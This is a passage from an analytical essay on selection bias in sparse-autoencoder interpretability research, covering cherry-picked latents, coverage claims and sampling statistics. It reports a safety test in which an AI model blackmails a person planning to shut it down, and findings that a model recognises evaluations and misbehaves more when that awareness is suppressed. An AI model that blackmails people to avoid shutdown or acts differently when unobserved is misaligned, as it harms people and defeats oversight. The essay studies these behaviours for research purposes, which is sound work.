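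The consequences are more serious in a safety audit. In a test scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that someone who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model normally refuses to take part, but amplifying one latent related to desperation made it resort to blackmail. Amplifying similar-looking latents had no effect. An auditor who chose to monitor one of those because of its label would have missed the latent that led to blackmail.

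### Hard-to-read latents that do something

The most direct evidence about neglected components comes from dense latents, which fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. They are hard to describe from examples, and some researchers suspected they were by-products of SAE training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the directions of these latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The density therefore comes from the model's activations and not from how researchers train SAEs.

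Some dense latents were easy to describe once the researchers looked beyond the words, such as those that track how far a token is from the start of its sentence. Others, near the end of the model, had no clear pattern. Removing some of this second group changed the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of its uncertainty, far more than removing randomly chosen latents did, so they seem to help set how confident the model is. Removing several others of this group had a negligible effect.

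A third kind, in the middle layers, appears to track whatever the current text is about. One pair of latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from press conferences in another. Steering with such pairs often pushed the model's continuation towards the topic the latent had marked in that text. For the pairs that steered best, a language model judge could usually match the continuation to examples from the same text. It rated only 2 to 5% of these cases unclear, compared with 53 to 80% when the examples came from other texts.

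A latent whose meaning changes with the text would look incoherent in a standard description, which pools examples from many texts, even though its effect on the output is quite specific. This is a plausible reason why some latents fail the usual tests of legibility while still contributing usefully to the model's output.

How far this extends is uncertain. The paper's percentages for one late layer imply that dense latents make up less than 1% of that dictionary, though each is active very often. A typical illegible latent fires much more rarely and could be far less important.

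### What happens when the SAE's errors go missing

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct has no latent to ablate, so researchers can test its importance only by removing all of it and running the model on the reconstruction. The model then predicts text worse, and Engels and colleagues found that both the linear and the nonlinear error contribute. This might be because the missing part contains information the model uses, or because later layers process the reconstruction badly.

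One way to test this is to compare the SAE's error with random noise of the same size. The blog post *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* reports that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing it with a random point at the same distance.

A commenter objected that random perturbations are an unfair baseline. The commenter argued that they do little damage because the model ignores most random directions, whereas an SAE's errors fall along directions that matter. This is a good reason to doubt that SAE errors are more harmful than other errors along those directions. But if the commenter is right, SAE errors are unlikely to be harmless noise, because the model is sensitive to the directions they fall along.

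An SAE's error can matter to the model's predictions even if it contains no unknown features. Shi and colleagues point out that the error mixes structure that SAEs represent poorly with mistakes in fitting the dictionary. For example, if an SAE makes the latent for "French" too weak, part of a legible feature ends up in the error. Restoring that part would improve the model's predictions but wouldn't reveal anything new.

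### Could the rest be noise or redundancy?

Legible latents may still be the ones a model uses cleanly, while most of the rest are noise or duplication. Steering gives this view some support, since amplifying a well-labelled latent often produces the effect expected from its label. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) adds evidence from SAEs trained on data with known features. Latents whose directions matched a feature better also had more specific effects on it, with a correlation of 0.657. Exceptions included one latent that closely matched its feature's direction but never fired when the feature was present.

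Noise is a reasonable explanation for latents that have no effect however researchers test them, and some dense latents may be like this. But it doesn't explain the latents that regulate confidence or track a text's topic.

A backup component affects the output only when the original stops working. An explanation of a particular answer can therefore often leave the backup out. But anyone who suppresses an easily interpreted latent to prevent dangerous behaviour has to account for backups, because the model may produce the same behaviour through components that nobody has described.

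Average effects can also hide that a component matters only on some prompts. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a latent that seemed important for identifying who receives an object in sentences such as "Tom and Mary went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to". The latent was involved only when the giver's name came first. In the same post, steering that worked on average pushed a significant fraction of examples in the wrong direction.

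A fairer test would take a random sample of latents, divide them into legible and illegible ones, and match the two groups by how often and how strongly they fire. Researchers could then remove each group all at once, so that no latent could make up for the loss of another in its group, and measure the damage both on average and on narrow sets of prompts. If removing the illegible group did about as much damage as removing the legible one, an account built on legible latents would leave out a good part of the computation. If it did much less, the bias would matter mainly for estimates of how legible a dictionary is.

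## What do papers claim about coverage, and what would support the claims?

Whether a skewed choice of components undermines a finding depends on what the researchers claim to have found. Four kinds of claim are easy to confuse:

- An existence claim is that a model has at least one component of some kind, such as a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge.
- A typicality claim is about most components or the average one, such as "most latents in this dictionary are interpretable".
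- A coverage claim is that a set of components accounts for a stated share of some whole, such as 80% of the variance.
- An absence claim is that a model or a dictionary has no component of some kind, such as a latent for deceiving users.

Selection doesn't weaken an existence claim if the example is sound. But a search through a huge dictionary can easily turn up unsound examples. If a latent has a one-in-a-million chance of passing some test by luck, about 12 of 12 million working latents will pass. The example therefore has to pass another test, on evidence not used in the search. Templeton and colleagues did this for the latents presented first in their paper. They labelled each latent from text that activates it, then amplified it on prompts where it was inactive. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest observed activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe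 itself as the bridge.

A claim that a component is typical requires a random sample or known sampling rates, and a single counterexample can't refute it. A claim about coverage requires a definition of the whole and a measurement over all of it. A claim that a component is absent is the hardest to support, because its strength depends on how likely the search was to find the component if it was there.

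### One sentence and its caveats

The first key result that Templeton and colleagues list is "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models." The sentence has no "some", "most" or "all", and such sentences can mean any of these in English. For example, "mosquitoes spread malaria" is true even though most mosquitoes don't, and "mosquitoes have six legs" is about nearly all of them.

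The evidence easily supports the claim that interpretable latents exist. The evidence that most latents are interpretable is weaker, because the comparison of random latents with random neurons showed only that latents are more interpretable on average.

The claims in the body of the paper are more qualified than those in the list. Templeton and colleagues introduce their four opening latents "just to demonstrate that interpretable features exist" and leave claims about most latents for later. In the introduction, they describe "many" latents as multilingual and responsive to both images and text, but the list omits "many" and describes the features in general as "highly abstract". They had found only one latent that worked across very different programming languages. It responds to errors in code, though a footnote adds that it may not cover every kind of error.

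Another finding in the same paper is much easier to interpret, because a reader can tell which latents it covers and how the researchers chose them. They took a random subset of latents from their smallest dictionary and compared each one's activity with that of every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of these latents, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

The paper states its limitations plainly, starting in the abstract, which describes the set of latents as incomplete. Later, the researchers write that they are probably "orders of magnitude short" of all the features, even in the one layer they studied, and have no estimate of the total. Finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more compute than training the model did.

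These caveats are about coverage, so a reader could still take the headline sentence as a claim about typical latents. Coverage doesn't determine what share of a dictionary's latents are interpretable. A dictionary could contain every feature and still be mostly illegible. To prevent the misreading, a paper would need to report the share of randomly drawn latents that are interpretable.

Templeton and colleagues also list two ways their results could mislead, including that a latent's effects might differ from what its activity suggests. They write that they have "not seen evidence" of either, but want to keep an open mind. How reassuring this is depends on how hard they looked. Two years later, other Anthropic researchers found pairs of latents that looked alike but had different effects on the output, such as the two latents for "green".

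### The charge of cherry-picking

Casper (2024) responded in *EIS XIII* on the day the paper came out, writing that Anthropic's work still relied on "illustrative examples, streetlight demos, and cherry-picked proofs of concept". He accused the company of overselling its results and began to wonder whether the research served public relations more than safety. He also complained that the paper ignored earlier work on interpretability illusions, such as the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, and that Anthropic did not submit its research to peer review.

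Casper called the headline sentence and two others "Motte and Bailey" claims. The term describes making a bold claim but defending only a modest one when challenged. Here, the bold claim would be that SAEs make large models interpretable, and the modest one that some interpretable latents exist.

Sixteen days earlier, Casper had published ten predictions about the paper, each with a probability. By his own count, Anthropic achieved three of the ten. He gave the paper $1-p$ points for each thing it did and $-p$ for each thing it didn't, where $p$ was his probability. The total is therefore

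$$\text{score} = (\text{number achieved}) - \sum p$$

The score was −0.74, so his probabilities must have added up to 3.74. The paper fell short of his expectations by less than one achievement out of ten, a milder disappointment than his post's tone suggests.

Casper's most useful suggestion was that Anthropic's researchers start with a fixed list of changes to a model's behaviour, try to make each one with an SAE, and compare the results with those of other methods. In their steering experiments, they had found a latent first and then showed what it could do. Researchers who choose a task after seeing the latent will tend to choose one that suits it.

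The best defense of the case studies is that they were existence proofs. Nobody had known whether SAEs would work on a large commercial model, and commenters on Casper's post pointed out that independent researchers couldn't run that experiment. Casper called the examples useful for science and did not consider SAE research misguided. The two sides did not disagree about practical value either, since Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had not shown any latent to be useful for safety.

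The reply that a hand-picked example is only an existence proof works for the modest claim that such examples exist, but not for a broader claim about SAEs in general. Researchers who give this reply when critics object to how they chose an example can't also use that example to support the broader claim when they summarize their results.

Casper also argued that loose wording can mislead people. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had told governments that recent advances had solved the problem of interpreting AI models. Commenters blamed the firm, since Anthropic's researchers had said clearly that much work remained. Casper agreed this was "basically fair", but he still expected sentences like the headline one to contribute to such misconceptions. According to another commenter, two people connected with the firm's letters later admitted that the claim was false.

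### Counterexamples from a replication

Two years later, Ronge and colleagues tested the same claims on Llama 3.1, with a separate SAE for each of its 32 layers. They first reproduced the basic results. One latent responded to words about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. The replication shows that such latents also exist in a model that anyone can download, which is valuable because outside researchers can't examine Claude 3 Sonnet.

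They then looked for failures and found plenty besides the coffin:

- A latent with a label about exposure to hazards also fired on exposure in photography.
- A latent labelled "Morocco" also fired on "morsel" and "morals".
- A latent supposedly about climate change fired on 97% of all tokens.
- Five latents in one layer all had labels about coffee. The researchers wrote ten terms to fit each label, but the matching latent responded most strongly to its own terms in only two of the five cases.

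Steering was just as unpredictable. Slightly amplifying a latent for tennis changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer. The model named tennis only at twice that strength.

Ronge and colleagues write that their findings are not representative. They argue that in safety-critical uses, even a few easily found failures are cause for concern. This is a good argument for checking any label before relying on it, but it does not establish how many labels are wrong.

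Ronge and colleagues found failures easily. If only one label in 10,000 were wrong, someone who checked 300 at random would have a 97% chance of finding no errors. Wrong labels are therefore probably more common than that, although the researchers did not pick latents at random.

### From a good example to a cause

Many claims about components are also causal. Joshi and colleagues sort them using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder. The lowest rung covers associations. If a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, refusal can be read from that layer, but the model may not use that information to decide. The middle rung covers interventions. If changing the activations makes the model refuse, they affect refusal on the prompts tested, though perhaps not on a new kind of jailbreak. The top rung covers claims about a single case, such as what change would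 have made the model refuse a particular request it had granted.

Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues place auto-interpretability scores on the lowest rung and circuit ablation on the middle one, because ablation shows that a circuit has an effect on the tested prompts but doesn't rule out that other circuits matter too.

When researchers steer a model with a hand-picked latent, the effect may not carry over to other prompts, and other latents may not behave the same way. Testing the same latent on a thousand more prompts addresses only the first problem.

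A circuit that perfectly reproduces a network's behavior may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was on. Many different parts of this network could each perform the whole computation alone, and a single part often had several valid interpretations. They also tested two different algorithms as explanations of the network, and both matched it perfectly.

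Coverage of 100% wouldn't prove that an explanation is right, because a conflicting explanation might also reach 100%. It is unclear how common this is in large networks, where nobody can list every candidate explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on neuroscientists' past mistakes to propose principles for inferring mechanisms from results. One principle is to distinguish whether a component matters from what it does. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches stops their song at once, but the birds recover it after permanent damage to the region. The immediate effect doesn't show that the region is necessary for song, because silencing it also disrupts the regions it connects to.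 Researchers who ablate attention heads have a similar problem, because later parts of the network can partly compensate. Hu and colleagues recommend investigating what a component does with experiments for which rival accounts predict different results.

Another of their principles is to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. Researchers who find a clean latent tend to assume that individual latents are the right level for explaining the behaviour, though a group of latents or a whole circuit might explain it better. None of the principles directly addresses how researchers choose which components to study, so a team could follow them all and still describe only the parts of a network that are easiest to interpret.

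### What developers' model reports claim

Anthropic describes SAE latents, attribution graphs and activation oracles as "practical tools for investigating model behavior" in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on how the company tested the model. Anthropic is claiming here that the tools are useful, without suggesting that they cover most of what the model does.

The 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a more specific claim. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic's researchers found that latents related to evaluations, including one for "AI safety", became active more often over the later stages of training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the latents also responded to emails meant to tempt the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed the latents, the model mentioned being tested much less and in some cases misbehaved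 more.

The researchers chose these latents for their connection to evaluations. That choice is reasonable for Anthropic's claim that the model recognizes tests and that this affects some of its behaviour.

Transformer adds that the model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models when its awareness of being tested was suppressed. The reassuring conclusion, that the model behaves well when it thinks nobody is testing it, is harder to support because it assumes that suppression removed most of that awareness. Other latents, including some whose labels don't mention tests, may also have carried it, as may the part of the activations that the SAE doesn't reproduce. The model mentioned tests less after suppression, which is some evidence that suppression worked, but a model can recognize a test without saying so.

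Anthropic chose latents differently for Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, describes an SAE about two thirds of the way through the model and a gradient-based search for latents with a large effect on the output. Their labels include "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Choosing latents by effect partly avoids the preference for legible ones, although readers still learn about them through their labels. The search also can't find a mechanism that the SAE doesn't capture at that layer, however large its effect.

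These findings are all about what is in a model, but safety decisions often depend on a claim that something is absent. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues gave an example of a claim they hoped to make one day, that suppressing certain latents gives "high assurance" that Claude won't help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. To support it, they would have to find the latents for such weapons and also show that the model couldn't give the same help without them.

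### How far a random sample goes

For a typicality claim, a random sample works well. Suppose a researcher draws $n$ latents at random and finds that a share $\hat p$ of them are legible. A standard 95% interval for the share in the whole dictionary, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

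If 70 of 100 randomly sampled latents are legible, the 95% confidence interval for the legible share of the whole dictionary runs from about 60% to 78%. If 700 of 1,000 are legible, it narrows to about 67% to 73%. These intervals are almost the same for a dictionary of ten thousand latents as for one of ten million.

The interval allows for luck in the draw but not for mistakes in judging the latents. If a judge accepts a fraction $a$ of the legible latents and a fraction $b$ of the illegible ones, and the true legible share is $s$, the judge will accept

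$$s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

of the sample. When Kim and colleagues sorted latents by auto-interpretability scores alone, they accepted 58% of the incoherent ones. If a judge with that error rate also accepts 90% of the legible latents, a result of 70% means a true share of only

$$s = \frac{0.70 - 0.58}{0.90 - 0.58} \approx 0.38$$

which is far outside the interval. That error rate comes from a set with many ambiguous latents, so a typical judge would probably do better. But with a judge like this, a larger sample would only give a more precise wrong answer. Checking some of the judgements by hand would help far more.

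Random samples are much less useful for absence claims. If a share $p$ of latents has some property, the chance that none of $n$ random latents has it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 300 latents shows the property, up to about 1% of the dictionary may still have it, which is 100,000 latents in a dictionary of ten million. If the judge detects the property only half the time, the limit doubles to 2%. If only one latent in the dictionary is dangerous, a researcher would have to randomly sample 95% of the dictionary to have a 95% chance of finding it.

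A targeted search is better for supporting claims that something is absent, although it would invalidate a claim about what is typical. Its value depends on how often it finds things that are there, which researchers can measure by training models with known hidden behaviours and counting how many the search finds.

The model can also represent something for which the dictionary has no latent. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had latents for about 60% of London's boroughs. Suppose that rate applies to some other concept, and that a researcher starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model represents it. If a perfect search of the dictionary finds no latent for the concept, the chance falls only to

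$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 29\%$$

For a rare concept, a dictionary is much less likely to have a latent, so finding none would change the estimate even less.

### Can readers detect cherry-picking afterwards?

Research on another kind of explanation, the counterfactual, suggests that examining published examples closely rarely reveals cherry-picking. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have changed a model's decision, for example that a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned more. The same decision usually has many valid counterfactual explanations, so whoever provides one can choose among them.

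*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as cherry-picked if it is not the best one under the provider's stated criterion. In the paper's example, a model rejects a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. It would have accepted her if she had been a man earning €28,000, or if she had been 31 with a permanent job and an income of €26,000.

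Two standard criteria for choosing an explanation are changing the fewest facts and making the smallest overall change, measured as a distance after putting every fact on a common scale. Under the first criterion, the bank should give her the explanation that mentions gender, which changes two facts instead of three. Under the second, it should give her the one that leaves gender out, which scores 1.025 instead of 1.044. If the bank looks at both explanations before it announces a criterion, it can choose the second criterion and give her the harmless explanation without breaking its own rule.

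Hinns and colleagues found that an auditor's ability to detect cherry-picking is extremely limited, even with full access to the procedure. Reasonable choices of method and settings often changed the usual quality measures more than cherry-picking did. They therefore recommend using standard, reproducible procedures that constrain the choice beforehand, rather than trying to detect manipulation afterwards.

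Their experiments did not involve SAEs, but interpretability researchers have at least as much freedom, since they choose the layer, the dictionary, the prompts, the pruning threshold and the measure of success. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that ordinary choices affect auto-interpretability scores more than the type of SAE does. It would therefore be hard to distinguish a suspiciously good example from a lucky one. Cherry-picking can also be unintentional, as when a researcher stops looking once a result makes sense.

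### What researchers could report, and the cost

Naming the denominator costs one sentence, and it can change a result completely. In one SAE for Pythia 70M, the most active tenth of the latents held 86% of the total activation. Suppose that 90% of those latents are legible, compared with 40% of the others, and that activation is spread evenly within each group. Then the legible share of the latents is

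$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 45\%$$

but the share of activation that belongs to legible latents is

$$0.86 \times 0.9 + 0.14 \times 0.4 = 83\%$$

Both figures are correct, and "mostly interpretable" on its own could refer to either. The main drawback of stating the denominator is that it can weaken the headline claim, since the researcher may have to explain why the lower figure is so low.

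A person can judge a random sample of 100 latents in about an hour and a half. Researchers can also stratify the sample by drawing a set number of latents from each of several groups and weighting the results by each group's share of the whole. In the Pythia example, a simple random sample of 100 would contain about ten of the most active latents, and the estimate of 83% would have a standard error of about eight percentage points. With 50 latents from each group, the standard error would be about four points. Researchers first have to run the SAE on a lot of text to measure every latent's activity, but most teams do this anyway to find examples. Random latents also take up space in a paper and are often dull to read about.

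Reporting failed cases takes little extra work if researchers keep a record from the beginning, but is nearly impossible if they don't. Suppose that one attribution graph in four gives satisfying insight, as Lindsey and colleagues estimated. A team that tries ten prompts then has a 94% chance of getting at least one good graph. If the true rate were one in twenty, the chance would still be 40%. A single good graph is therefore weak evidence about the rate, and reporting "three of the twelve prompts we tried" is much more informative. The team has already read the failed graphs, so it only has to decide what counts as a failure, preferably before trying any prompts, and accept that critics will quote the reported rate.

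Random baselines take more compute, because researchers have to train at least one extra SAE, either on a randomized copy of the model or with some of the SAE's own parts kept random. For a dictionary as large as Anthropic's, this could double the compute. Using a smaller dictionary at the same layer would be a reasonable compromise, although the result might not apply to the larger one. A baseline is most important when the claim is that a high score shows what the model has learned, and least important for an existence claim already supported by a strong intervention.

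Fixing the selection rule in advance is probably the hardest habit to adopt, because researchers find interesting things by exploring. A team can still explore one set of prompts freely, then write down how it will choose and score cases and apply that rule to prompts nobody has looked at. The rule has to cover the ranking and the measure of success as well as the prompts, since a team that chooses its criterion afterwards can justify almost any explanation. This approach leaves fewer prompts for exploration, and the rule may turn out to be a bad one. If it does, the team can publish the result under the original rule, explain what went wrong, and report the improved analysis as exploratory.
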